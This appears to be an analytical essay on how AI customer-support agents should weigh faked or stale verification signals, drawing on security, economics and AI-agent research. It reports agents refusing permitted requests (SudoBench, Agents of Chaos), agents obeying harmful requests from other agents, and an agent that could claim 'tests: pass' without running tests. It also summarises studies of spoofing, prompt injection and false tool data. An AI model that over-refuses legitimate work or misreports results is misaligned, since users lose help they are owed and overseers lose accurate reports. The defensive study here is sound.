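For example, suppose a stolen account is worth $50 to a thief and the takeover costs everyone else $300. The cost of faking a match is spread evenly across attackers from $0 to $100. The service sends every mismatch to the $1 check, which stops all attacks, and lets a random share $r$ of matches skip it. A faked match is then worth $50r$ dollars to an attacker, so the share of attackers who fake one is $s = r/2$.

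| Matches let through without the extra check | Attackers who fake a match | Chance of attack after a match | Cost to the service per 10,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.05% | $10,000 |
| 28% | 14% | 0.19% | $8,900 |
| 56% | 28% | 0.33% | $10,000 |
| All | 50% | 0.56% | $16,300 |

In the top row, a match almost rules out an attack, so the service lets more matches through. Attackers respond by faking more of them. The process can only settle at a faking rate of 56%, where the chance of attack after a match is exactly at the break-even point. At that rate, the service pays $10,000, the same as if it had no location signal and checked everyone. If nobody could fake a match, letting every match through would cost about $2,090.

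The best choice is to let only 28% of matches through and keep to that rate. This is hard to defend afterwards, because the checks keep the chance of attack so low (0.19% in the service's own data) that every extra check on a match will look like a waste of money.

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, prove that a decision-maker who gives a piece of data a fixed weight should commit to using it less than seems right at the time. In their example, the decision-maker starts with a weight of 1 and keeps refitting as people respond, until the weight settles at 0.7. The best weight might be 0.6, even though the best fit to the data collected under that rule would be 0.75. Frankel and Kartik note that competition makes this commitment difficult, since a bank that underuses credit data puts itself at a disadvantage to other banks.

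The table assumes that attackers know $r$ and that their number stays the same. Some attackers would probably give up if attacks paid less, which would help the service. The random checks could also help more than the table shows if failing one had consequences for the attacker. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) focuses on this risk of being audited.

The process also may not settle. When Dalvi and colleagues let their filter and spammer keep adapting, the filter's performance swung back and forth between two levels. The words that spammers had added stopped counting as evidence of legitimate mail, so spammers dropped them, and the words became good evidence again. A value of $s$ measured months ago may therefore be too high or too low.

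Even if one service limits how much it relies on a signal, the signal may still become less informative if other services rely on it too. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) shows that letting more observers see people's behaviour can make it less informative to the observers who could already see it. A thief who has learned to fool one bank's location check can use the same skill against a shop, so each new service that relies on location gives thieves more reason to learn it.

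### The cost of faking as a measure of worth

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) examines when a characteristic that people can change is still good evidence about them. An employer can't see how productive applicants are but can see their education. Education separates more productive applicants from less productive ones only if the more productive ones can get it more easily. If it were equally hard for everyone, everyone would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing.

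In his example, some workers are worth 1 to the employer and others are worth 2. Each unit of education costs the first group 1 and the second group ½. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers would have to spend 1.5 to earn 1 more, so they don't get the education. The more productive workers do, because it costs them only 0.75. The employer can then tell the groups apart perfectly, even though education doesn't make anyone more productive in this example.

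A matching location meets half of this condition, because it costs the owner nothing. It separates owners from thieves completely only if every thief would have to spend more to fake it than they stand to gain. Spence also observed that a characteristic can be informative for some jobs and not for others. Similarly, a match that costs $5 to fake would protect an account worth $2 to a thief but do little to protect a short Instagram username that collectors would pay thousands for.

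A downstream agent should probably consider how hard a signal is to fake before considering how accurate it has been. Freeman and colleagues classify login signals partly by their "cost to mimic", which includes money, programming effort and time. The browser's description of itself is very easy to copy. Getting an IP address on the victim's network takes more effort, and getting the victim's exact address is usually quite hard.

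A signal that is hard to fake can still be weak evidence. An attacker can't learn the usual time between a user's logins from a single phishing page, and would have to wait between logins to imitate it. But in a rough look at LinkedIn's data, this timing was very similar for owners and attackers, so it did little to distinguish them even when nobody faked it.

Some of these costs have a market price. Many services text a code to confirm that a new account has a real phone number. The University of Cambridge runs an index of what sellers charge to get a fake account through this step. The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025) reports that throwaway numbers typically cost less than 30 US cents, and Min's *Cheap online fake accounts make misinformation a ‘thriving underground market’, study finds* (2025) gives a lowest price of 8 cents. The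 university attributes high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and rules requiring photo ID.

At those prices, a verified phone number is almost no evidence that an account is honest. The prices don't apply to a code sent to the number already on an owner's account. An agent that sees only "phone: verified" can't tell whether the check would cost 30 cents to fake or much more.

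### Deciding without knowing $s$

No service knows exactly how many attackers can fake a signal. Dalvi and colleagues assumed that the filter and the spammer know everything about each other, and admitted that this is unlikely in practice. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, call it unrealistic to assume a perfectly informed attacker, and study how attackers could learn enough about a filter by probing it. The defender's ignorance is arguably a more serious problem than the attacker's for the discounting formula, which may seem useless if one of its inputs is unknown.

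The most direct response is to estimate $s$. To calculate the likelihood ratio, the service needs to know only what share of attacks matched the location, not which attackers faked it and which matched by luck. Suppose a fraud team confirms 30 takeover attempts, and the location matched in 10. That implies an $s$ of about 30%, just above the break-even point of 28%. But with only 30 cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 49%, so the data don't settle whether the check is worth using. The sample may also be biased. LinkedIn's labelled attacks left out most of those its defences had blocked, because nobody could confirm that they were attacks.

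A bound on $s$ is often enough, because the agent only needs to know which side of the break-even point $s$ is on. For losses above $1,880 or below $95, the value of $s$ doesn't affect the decision. For losses in between, the agent can use the cost of faking the signal to judge $s$. If anyone can buy a matching connection for much less than the account is worth, it is sensible to assume that $s$ is high. A small error near the break-even point also loses little. A service that skips the check because it thinks $s$ is 25%, when it is really 35%, loses about 22 cents per matching request.

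A service can also act on its average estimate of $s$, because the likelihood ratio rises linearly with $s$ and so the expected cost depends only on that average. Suppose a fraud team thinks there is a 70% chance that nobody can fake the signal and a 30% chance that everyone can. Its average estimate is 30%, which is high enough to justify the extra check. The team is then right not to rely on the signal, even though it thinks the signal is probably sound.

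The most cautious option is to assume that every attacker can fake a match, and so to check matching requests anyway. With a $300 loss, this wastes about 84 cents per matching request if no attacker can fake a match. If every attacker can, skipping the check loses about $2.16 more per request than checking. Without information about $s$, the worst-case plan therefore has the smaller maximum regret. For a $100 loss the comparison reverses, because checking could waste up to 95 cents and skipping the check could cost only about 5 cents.

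In *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2023) give a stronger reason not to trust a single cost estimate. They study rules that combine many features, when the designer must commit to one rule without knowing exactly what each feature costs to change. They prove that, for some populations, even a small error in the assumed costs can make a rule that should have been perfect no better than guessing. They propose choosing the rule with the smallest worst-case loss over a range of plausible costs, and advise making that range no wider than necessary.

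Their result concerns the worst possible population, so it doesn't show that rough estimates usually fail. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, using a cost function they assumed was only roughly right. The method still beat a standard classifier, even when spammers did only a little gaming. With a single yes-or-no signal, errors in $s$ also change the answer gradually, as the 22-cent example shows. Errors are more dangerous when a risk score combines dozens of signals that attackers can trade off against each other. Finding the best rule can then be impractical even when the costs are known. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that, under a standard assumption in computer science, no efficient method can always find the best rule, or even one that no small change would improve.

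An online service handles requests every day, whereas the designer in Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's model gets only one attempt. The service can therefore send a random sample of matching requests to the extra check and count how many turn out to be attacks. If half of attackers can fake a match, 10,000 such checks should find about 56 attacks. The service would have to investigate the failures, since some honest owners also fail, and repeat the exercise as attackers adapt. The AI agent can't do this within one conversation, so it depends on someone else to measure the signal and pass on the result.

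## How AI agents treat claims from other components

An agent that can't measure a signal itself has to decide how far to believe what other components report. This is easy to confuse with deciding whose instructions to follow, which AI companies have published detailed rules about. A component's reports can be right or wrong whether or not it has the authority to instruct the agent.

### Whose instructions to follow

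OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, ranks instructions by source. OpenAI's rules come first, then instructions from the developer who builds the product, then those from the user. The lowest level, "No Authority", includes the output of tools, which are programs the model can call. If a web page contains an instruction to forward the user's emails, the model should treat it as information about the page, not as an order.

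A person with authority can delegate it to a tool's output. For example, someone who asks a coding assistant to add a feature probably wants it to follow the project's own instruction files. OpenAI updated the document on 18 August 2026, and its *Model Release Notes* (2026) mention clearer guidance on false or unsupported premises but no change to the authority of tools.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Model Spec's ranking of instructions as "a framework for deciding which instructions should apply". The field "identity verified: yes" contains no instruction, so the ranking doesn't settle whether to believe it. The Model Spec recommends that developers tell the model enough about each tool to judge whether the tool is trustworthy, but the model still has to make that judgment.

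Authority and reliability can come apart in both directions:

| | Right about the fact | Wrong about the fact |
|---|---|---|
| May give the agent instructions | A business stating its current refund policy | A business stating that all users have logged in, after opening the chat to guests |
| May not give the agent instructions | A database returning the email address on file | A location check that a thief has fooled with a rented connection |

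The ranking also gives a user's authority to whoever is typing, so if a thief reaches the support chat and types "change my email address", that counts as a user's instruction. The ranking does not establish whether the person typing owns the account, which is a question of fact.

An operator's standing instruction that users are already verified is both an order to treat everyone as verified and a claim that they have been. The order has the developer's authority, and the business is accepting a risk by giving it, but the claim may be out of date.

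### Why defences against injected instructions can miss a false fact

Defences against prompt injection detect text meant to instruct the agent, or train the model to ignore it. They don't help when a location check is fooled, because the result, "location: familiar", contains no instructions. The service's own software writes it in the usual format and sends it through the usual channel. Tracking where the field came from doesn't help either, because it did come from the location check.

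*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) lists "judgment manipulation" as a separate problem, in which hostile content changes an agent's decision without the agent mistaking data for a command. An agent has to read data to decide anything, so it can't avoid the risk by ignoring data.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from attacks on ChatGPT. The most effective attacks increasingly resemble the tricks con artists use on people, and filters usually miss them. Spotting these malicious inputs is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. A false "verified" field is even harder to spot, because the component reporting it was itself fooled and there is no lie to detect.

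### What agents do with false data

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested how models respond to false data with no added instructions. They gave 14 models a web search, a second AI agent that summarised documents, or a program that ran calculations, and then altered the relevant content in the tool's output. In one case, the search results named a former German chancellor as the current one.

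| Tool | False content reached the final answer | The same, where the model was right without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Second agent's summaries | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Calculations | 35.5% | 33.5% |

A search tool is meant to supply facts that the model lacks, so the middle column isn't by itself evidence of bad judgement. The last column is harder to excuse, because there the models abandoned correct answers.

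Many of the 14 models were small or cheap versions. Yang and colleagues also ran part of the search test on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. These stronger models still repeated the false answer about half the time, and did so on 33% to 40% of the questions they had answered correctly without searching.

Models often repeated false content even after noting a problem in their reasoning. When two Qwen models gave a false calculation as their answer, their written reasoning had mentioned a conflict in 88% to 96% of cases and the correct value in 64% to 73%. Across the search and calculation tests, only 4.2% of the answers that repeated false content warned the user. A support agent might likewise write that a request looks odd and then change the email address anyway.

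*Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) compares agents that received tool results with agents that received no evidence. Reliable results helped, but persistently misleading ones could leave an agent worse off than having none. Similarly, an agent that fully trusts a fooled location check could do worse than one that receives no location information.

These experiments probably understate the difficulty for identity checks. A model can check a claim about German chancellors against its training data and can redo a sum, but its only information about a stranger in the chat is what the service passes on. Yang and colleagues found that models accepted false search results more often for fast-changing facts, and false summaries more often for papers published after the models were trained.

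*Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (Bronder, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5 on facts it couldn't know. The model had to give the colour code assigned to an invented item, or abstain if it had too little information. When a retrieved record contained the wrong code, the model gave that code in 14 of 24 trials. In a repeat four days later, it did so in 7 of 24.

The model's trust in the record may have been partly reasonable, since it had no evidence that the record was wrong and the task had told it to retrieve that record. But a false claim didn't need to look like an official tool result to mislead the model. In a later version, the same kind of claim in ordinary text misled it in all 60 trials, compared with 57 of 60 for a tool result.

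The same model did much better when it could check. In a separate run, Bronder invited it to use a tool that always returned the correct code. The model used the tool in all 144 trials and never gave a false code. That is encouraging, but a support agent will seldom have a check that is free and never wrong.

### Whether warning labels help

A service could measure how often a signal is wrong and pass that error rate to the agent. This works only if the agent changes its behaviour when the rate changes. Yang and colleagues attached reliability labels to false search results and told six models, most of them small, to take the labels into account.

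| Label on the false result | Models that repeated it, on average |
|---|---|
| None | 75.4% |
| "High" reliability | 74.9% |
| "Low" reliability | 70.3% |
| 0.95 | 73.7% |
| 0.10 | 71.5% |

The gap between 0.10 and 0.95 was only about two percentage points, although a model that used these numbers properly would treat them very differently. Telling the models to verify conflicting results with further tool calls worked about as well as the "low" label, cutting the search figure from 75.4% to 70.0%. It worked better for calculations, where the rate fell from 40.2% to 30.4%. Training the models further gave limited gains.

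Bronder's "unchecked" label may have done harm. When the record carried this label and other cautions, Claude Opus 5 still followed false records in 15 of 24 trials, but its use of correct records fell from 11 of 12 to 3 of 12. The samples are small, and Bronder changed ten fields at once, so this doesn't show that the label itself caused the drop.

*Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) found much larger effects in models that decide whether to approve another agent's action. Some of these models approved far more risky actions when an "unverified" label was removed from a claim of authorisation. The label could be lost without an attack, because AI components that summarised or shortened the message often dropped it and kept the claim. Most of the eleven models were small or older, and some approved risky actions even with the label.

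The labels probably mattered more in Hu's test because they bore directly on the decision. The models had to judge whether an action was authorised, and the label marked the authorisation as unconfirmed. But caution had a downside here too. The label made some models reject more harmless requests, and an explicit instruction to distrust unverified claims led some to refuse legitimate ones.

*SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measures both kinds of error together, using 135 pairs of nearly identical requests. In one pair, a memo asks the agent to email a client's contact list to a colleague. A label identifies the memo's author as a verified colleague in one version and an unverified outsider in the other. The agent has to send the list in the first version and refuse in the second. Other pairs vary the user's permissions.

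Ten models took the test in April and May 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Without labels or permissions, the two versions looked the same, and the models got both right only by chance, in 5.8% of pairs. With both labels and permissions, they got both versions right in 49% of pairs. They failed to complete about 37% of the permitted requests, and when they gave a reason, it was most often that the data was sensitive. In roughly another 14% of pairs, they carried out both the permitted request and the forbidden one.

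The labels in SudoBench are always true, because Siu and colleagues excluded attacks on identity verification. A model could get a perfect score while accepting "Authenticated: true" every time, and that model would act on every successful spoof. SudoBench tests the necessary skill of using accurate information properly, but not whether agents question information that may be false.

Making a label more trustworthy can also make outcomes worse. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) tested MiniMax-M3 agents that could see the identities attached to other components. Proving that those identities were genuine increased the final harm in every setup, apparently because the agents then gave them more weight. Hiding the identities improved 20 of 24 measures. A digital signature on a "verified" field could have a similar effect if an agent treats proof of who sent the field as proof that it is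 correct.

### Trust between agents

The other component may also be an AI agent. In *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) varied how much one agent trusted another. One agent held sensitive information, and the other asked for help with a task. For example, an agent acting as project manager might need the team's total payroll for a budget. A list of names and salaries would reveal more than it needed.

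The study set trust at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 and ran 1,488 conversations across 19 scenarios, using DeepSeek, Qwen, GPT and the small Llama-3-8B. Its main measure was the share of conversations in which the final output contained more information than the task needed. Higher trust helped the agents complete tasks but led them to reveal more, and the size of the effect differed between models. Either adding a third agent as a guardian or splitting up the sensitive information reduced the leaks.

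The trust setting also changed how strictly the agent refused requests and how much detail it gave, so the experiment's design partly produced the greater disclosure at 0.9. The study measured what agents reveal, not whether they believe a false report. It is better evidence that trust involves a trade-off than of how large the trade-off is. The models are now old, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on newer ones.

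*The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) reports that all 18 models tested in July 2025 complied with harmful requests from other agents. Some of these models had refused the same requests when they came from other sources.

Ordinary software can make the same mistake. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) gives the example of a program that searches an agent's report for the words "tests: pass" and accepts the work if it finds them. An agent can write those words without running the tests, but the program treats them as proof that the tests passed.

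### Tests of customer-service agents

Several tests include identity checks. *τ-Knowledge* (2026) requires an agent to confirm any two of a customer's date of birth, email address, phone number and postal address before opening their records. *VAmoS Bench* (2026) simulates a bank's card line, where some callers press the agent to skip verification. In *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026), which simulates an energy or water company's billing line, the software itself blocks access to an account until the check succeeds.

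These tests cover whether the agent carries out the check, not whether the check reached the right answer. A thief who knows the customer's phone number and postal address would satisfy the τ-Knowledge rule, and an agent that then opened the records would have followed its policy. The policy also doesn't require agents to verify a customer more than once in a conversation. This saves honest customers trouble, but the agent may then rely on a stale result.

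*KC-Bench* (2026) comes closer to testing whether agents doubt what they are told. Customers of a simulated shop give details that conflict with its records, and the agent should notice the conflict and ask about it before going further. Agents missed these conflicts about as often when the name and email address obviously belonged to different people as when they looked alike. They also did no better with one simple request than with three complicated ones. This suggests that the agents weren't comparing the fields at all.

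No experiment appears to have given a customer-service agent a false "identity verified: yes" and counted how often it changed the account. The evidence from searches, colour codes and memos suggests that many agents would accept the field. The newest model in the experiments on false data is Claude Opus 5, which Bronder tested in August 2026, and companies have since released more capable models.

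Agents can also be too suspicious. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), two agents refused an urgent emailed request because it looked like a con. When the tester offered a photograph and answers to personal questions as proof, one agent objected that the requester controlled those methods. That objection is good, and would also have applied to the code in the Instagram breach, which went to an address the attacker had supplied. But neither agent seriously considered that the claim might be true. A customer who has lost their phone and access to their mailbox could be refused the same way.

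The agents also took each other's agreement as confirmation, and one praised the "good redundancy". Neither had questioned the other's reasoning, so the second opinion added little.

### How people handle the same problem

People also give too much weight to a computer's output, a tendency psychologists call *automation bias*. Bronder compares language models to people in this respect and cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which describes two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong recommendation, as when a support worker sees "verified" on the screen and resets the password. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system raised no alarm.

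Parasuraman and Manzey found that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners, and that training and instructions don't reliably prevent it. Prompts and further training also have modest effects on language models, although the causes may differ. People often overlook a problem because they are busy with other tasks and have stopped checking, whereas the Qwen models frequently noticed the conflict and gave the false number anyway.

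Support staff may also skip the check entirely. In July 2025, the bleach maker Clorox sued Cognizant, which ran its IT help desk, over a cyberattack in August 2023. Clorox alleges that a hacker phoned the help desk posing as an employee, and that Cognizant's staff reset passwords and login protections without verifying the caller's identity. Clorox put its losses at about $380 million.

Cognizant rejects the claim. It said that Clorox had hired it for a narrow set of help desk services, which it had reasonably performed, and that it did not manage Clorox's cybersecurity. It also blamed the damage on Clorox's inadequate defences.

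If the allegation is true, automation bias is a poor explanation, because no computer had wrongly marked the caller as genuine. The staff would have acted as if only employees could call the employee help desk, which is the silent form of inherited assurance.

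## Whether to rely on earlier checks or assume they failed

AI agents often believe false data and sometimes refuse honest requests. This section is about what they should do when a request has passed earlier checks. One policy is *reliance*, where the agent accepts a pass unless it sees a specific reason to doubt it. The opposite is *assumed failure*, where the agent acts as if an attacker had already got past every earlier check, and looks for other evidence before doing anything risky.

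### The case for reliance

#### Earlier checks have evidence that the agent lacks

A location check can compare a connection with months of earlier logins, and a risk score can draw on attacks against other accounts. The agent sees only a few fields and a message, so if it overrules the risk score because the message seems wrong, it replaces a judgement based on a lot of data with one based on very little.

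Giving the agent all the data behind the earlier checks would harm privacy. *Privacy Considerations for Risk-Based Authentication Systems* (Wiefling, Tolsdorf and Lo Iacono, 2023) points out that risk-based login checks already require users to expose potentially sensitive data such as IP addresses. Copying that data into every support chat would expose it further.

However, the location check ran before anyone asked to change an email address, so the agent has information about what the customer wants that the check didn't use. Someone who favors relying on earlier checks can reply that the agent should act on whatever it learns in the conversation. That is reasonable, but it makes the policy depend on how hard the agent looks for reasons to doubt.

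#### Doubting everyone locks out honest customers

Doerfler and colleagues found that 52% of legitimate users failed to sign in when Google challenged them. Thomas and Moscicki (2019) wrote in *New research* that Google doesn't challenge every login because doing so could lock out legitimate users. In an experiment, 38% of users didn't have their phone to hand, and another 34% couldn't remember their secondary email address.

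Nearly everyone Google challenged soon got in, so the challenge arguably delayed these people rather than locking them out. Their success rate was slightly higher than the 95.8% for people who only had to enter a password. Someone who fails a login challenge can often go back to a device they have used before, but a customer who needs account recovery may not have one. During recovery, owners passed only 42% of challenges that used a texted code and 22% of those that used a backup email address. Those figures come from familiar devices or networks, so a customer with a new phone on a hotel's Wi-Fi would probably do worse.

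Suppose 9,900 owners and 100 attackers request account recovery, and the service asks each for a texted code. If 42% of owners pass, about 5,700 would fail the first time, or 57 for every attacker. Many would recover their accounts another way later. But Google didn't let people who failed a strong challenge switch to a weaker type, because a thief could do the same. Under that rule, some owners would have to wait until they reached a trusted device or network.

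Too many obstacles can also weaken security. *Evaluation of Real-World Risk-Based Authentication at Online Services Revisited* warns that users who find two-factor login inconvenient may avoid it or share their codes. In *With safety and security, more can be less*, Norman (2004) describes a similar "dedicated worker problem", in which the people keenest to get their work done prop open locked doors. Support staff might likewise find ways around an agent that refuses too often.

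*SoK: Cryptographic Key Recovery for Cryptoasset Custody and Financial Technologies* (2026), a review of how owners of digital assets regain access, found that measures against permanent loss often give attackers new ways to gain access. Lockout and theft each appeared in 16 entries in its catalogue of failures. The catalogue reflects what researchers have studied, so the equal counts don't show that lockout and theft are equally common.

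#### The whole system is responsible for the result

Engineers divide work so that each component can do one job well. By this reasoning, a support agent doesn't need to repeat the location check, just as a bank clerk doesn't need to inspect the locks.

If every component relies on another to perform a check, the check may never happen. Instagram's recovery tool, for example, accepted an address and left other code to reject it. A defender of reliance can reasonably reply that the service should assign each check to a named component and test that it runs, but this justifies relying only on checks that have been assigned. If an agent hasn't been told that another component performs a check, it is guessing when it assumes that one does.

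### The case for assuming failure

#### Every action needs its own authority

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) includes *complete mediation* among its eight design principles for shared computers: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." Saltzer and Schroeder advise being sceptical of any proposal to save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the user's authority may have changed since.

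They apply the principle to maintenance and recovery as well as normal operation. By recovery they mean getting a computer system running again, but account recovery is a similar exception to the normal routine, and Instagram's email comparison was missing from it.

Checking everything all the time would make a service unusable. Saltzer and Schroeder describe their eight principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, and another of the principles is that protection should be easy to use. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, a 2026 survey, applies complete mediation to "sensitive resources", a much narrower category than every object.

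For our locked-out customer, complete mediation requires a check, at the moment of the change, that this person may replace this address. The agent doesn't have to question the customer or believe that the earlier checks were wrong. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats the AI agent itself as untrusted and has a separate monitor validate every request it makes. Under that arrangement, even a trusting agent could satisfy complete mediation, which a very suspicious agent would violate if its access to accounts were unchecked.

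#### Passing one gate doesn't vouch for later requests

Companies used to put strong defences around their networks and trust whatever was inside. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), NIST's guide to the alternative, compares this to an airport, where everyone past the security checkpoint is trusted in the boarding area. *Zero trust* means making the trusted area as small as possible by moving checks closer to whatever they protect. A connection from the company's own office isn't trusted for that reason alone, and a successful login doesn't make every later request equally valid.

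Despite its name, a zero trust system still relies on signals. It can combine location, time of day, device state and past behaviour into a score, and a company can set a different threshold for each resource. If the score is too low, the user may be able to read a file but not change it.

The main difference is how long a check's result counts and what it counts for. The company keeps re-evaluating trust, for example when the user requests something new or behaves unusually. But Rose and colleagues let a check from "sometime recently" count, and they warn that continually prompting people who are behaving normally makes a system hard to use. An agent can therefore follow zero trust and still give some earlier passes weight.

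Rose and colleagues limit their rules to work within an organisation or with its partners, and exclude anonymous and consumer-facing services, because a company can't impose its internal policies on customers. The rules may therefore not apply to a support agent at all. This is a serious limitation, since a company can give managed laptops to its employees but not to everyone with an Instagram account.

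They allow some zero trust policies for registered customers, though, and the argument against inherited trust doesn't depend on who employs the user. So the support agent can use a familiar location as one input to a new decision about the email address, but not as the only basis for it.

#### A wrong refusal is safer than a wrong approval

Saltzer and Schroeder also argue that systems should refuse by default. A fault in a mechanism that grants permission tends to cause refusals, which people soon notice, while a fault in one that refuses only for specific reasons tends to let requests through, which can go unnoticed. Since an agent can't tell a fooled check from a sound one, this reasoning favours assuming that earlier checks failed.

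But a wrong refusal isn't always noticed or harmless. An employee who can't open a file can call the IT desk, while a locked-out customer may have nobody to call. In most account takeovers, a wrong refusal is still easier to repair than a wrong approval, because the service can let the owner back in the next day, whereas a thief may copy private messages within minutes. However, if an airline's agent refuses to rebook a passenger whose flight leaves tonight, apologising the next day won't help. The argument for assuming that earlier checks failed therefore holds only when a mistaken approval would be harder to repair than a mistaken refusal.

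### The regress objection

If attackers can fool every check, they can also fool any check the agent adds. The agent would then need another check on that one, and so on. An agent that assumed every check had failed, and took this assumption literally, could never act.

This is a good argument against demanding certainty, which Saltzer and Schroeder never did. They assume that nobody knows how to build a system without flaws, and offer principles for making flaws fewer and less serious. An extra check is worth adding if it separates owners from attackers well enough to justify the burden it adds. The options differ widely in Google's data. The ratios below are calculated from the pass rates that Doerfler and colleagues report.

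| Proof requested | Owners who passed during recovery | Phishers who passed | Owners' rate divided by phishers' rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving a prompt on a phone | 55% | 1% | 55 |
| Code sent by text | 42% | 4% | 11 |
| Answer to a security question | 22% | 7% | 3 |
| Code sent to a backup email address | 22% | 8% | 3 |
| Date the owner created the account | 13% | 9% | 1.4 |
| The phone number on the account | 61% | 74% | 0.8 |

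Phishers could give the phone number more often than owners could, so a correct answer counted against ownership. They had probably obtained the number from the same fake page that collected the password. Giving the account's creation date was little better as proof. Completing a prompt on the phone was strong evidence of ownership, although nearly half of owners failed to do it.

The two groups faced these challenges in partly different circumstances, and a small error in the phishers' 1% pass rate would change the top ratio a lot. The prompt was also weaker against targeted attackers, who passed it 10% of the time. None of the six challenges is perfect, but it would be wrong to treat them all as equally doubtful for that reason.

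Saltzer and Schroeder describe another way to compare checks, the *work factor*, which measures the resources needed to defeat a mechanism against those the attacker has. A four-letter password has 456,976 possibilities. That may be enough against someone typing guesses by hand, but a computer making a million guesses a second could try them all in less than half a second. They warn that the work factor is often impossible to calculate, because attackers look for mistakes that let them bypass the mechanism.

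They also recommend requiring two separate "keys", so that no single deception is enough. A password and a phone number don't qualify, because one phishing page can collect both.

### Whether more guards can mean less security

Adding a sceptical agent could also make the earlier checks worse. After the September 2001 attacks, experts called for more guards at American nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could backfire. He described three problems: shared failures, which weaken any set of layers; *social shirking*, where people make less effort because others are on duty; and overcompensation, where managers take more risks because they feel safer.

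Sagan gives an example of shirking in The American Scholar's *On the Brink*. In August 2007, a US Air Force crew flew from North Dakota to Louisiana without knowing that their bomber carried six nuclear-armed cruise missiles. Nobody had double-checked the missiles, because everyone assumed someone else would. Norman suspects the same cause in the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which apparently had switches installed upside down even though more than 100 people took part in its reviews.

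Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replies that Sagan warns that extra guards could do harm but doesn't prove that they do. Sagan's example assumes that a lone guard is 75% effective and that each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn instead assumes that each additional guard lowers effectiveness proportionally. The table shows the force's overall effectiveness under Sagan's assumption and two of Bunn's, if each guard succeeds or fails independently.

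| Guards | Each addition subtracts 15 points | Each addition cuts effectiveness by 15% | Each addition cuts effectiveness by 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Under Sagan's assumption, the third guard makes the site slightly less secure, and six guards are useless. With a 5% reduction, extra guards keep helping. Bunn says nobody knows which curve is right and recommends finding out through exercises with mock attackers. He also thinks guards may become more effective in a larger force, because they are less likely to run away if they expect to win.

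In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan simulated Sagan's three mechanisms. Shirking alone wasted guards but didn't stop security from reaching its target, because managers kept hiring. However, the larger force gave terrorists more chances to place someone inside. The size of these effects depends on assumed figures, so we can't use the simulation to estimate how much real guards relax.

Adding another layer of checks can lead the people who configure the other layers to relax. If the agent assumes earlier checks failed and asks for more proof, the fraud team may loosen the location check to reduce complaints. If the agent relies on earlier checks, its developers may leave out the final check because they know a fraud team exists. Bunn's advice applies to both cases. The service should test each layer separately and keep testing after it adds another.

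### Four hard cases

If a traveller buys a new phone abroad and asks for help logging in, earlier checks may flag her as suspicious because the location and device are both unfamiliar. An agent that relies on those checks may refuse her. An agent that assumes they failed might not treat her any better, since it would also demand more proof. But an agent that doubts every pass and accepts every warning is just being strict, because checks can mistakenly flag account owners as well as pass thieves.

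Asking her for a texted code makes sense if she kept her phone number. In the Google study, 62% of people on unfamiliar devices passed that challenge, compared with 5% for a code sent to a backup email address. While she finds a way to prove who she is, the agent could help with anything that doesn't expose or change the account.

The next customer owns an account that a thief has taken over, changing its email address and phone number. The thief's laptop is now the familiar device, so the owner looks like the intruder. If the agent relies on the earlier checks, it favours the thief. It may also favour the thief if it assumes those checks failed, because a code sent to the contact details on file would go to the thief. The address comparison that Meta promised would also give the wrong answer.

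Recovery schemes that use a waiting period can also fail here. *SoK: Web Authentication in the Age of End-to-End Encryption* (2024) describes one in which anyone can request access to an account, and the service grants it after a delay unless the owner objects. The scheme assumes that the owner is either logged in and can reject a false request, or locked out, in which case nobody will object. But a thief who is logged in can reject the true owner's request. The agent should therefore not treat current control of an account as proof of ownership. Blocking further changes from both sides is safer until someone can examine the account's earlier history.

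Suppose a caller with the usual location, a recognised laptop and a low risk score asks to replace the email address and phone number and switch off two-factor login, all at once. An agent that relies fully on the signals would comply, while one that assumes the checks failed would stop the caller. But the second agent would also stop someone who only wanted to change a notification setting, because it doesn't consider how unusual a request is.

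Rose and colleagues describe a better approach, in which the system raises an alert when a personnel officer who normally opens 20 to 30 employee records a day suddenly opens more than 100, even though the login was valid. An unusual request is evidence that wasn't available to the earlier checks. It justifies asking for proof that doesn't depend on the location or the laptop, but it doesn't prove fraud, since an owner who has just escaped an abusive partner might want the same three changes.

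Finally, the business that deploys the agent may tell it that all users are verified. The agent has the most reason to rely on this kind of statement, because the business knows its own systems and has authority over the agent. If a customer wants to see an order's delivery date, the agent should normally accept the statement and help.

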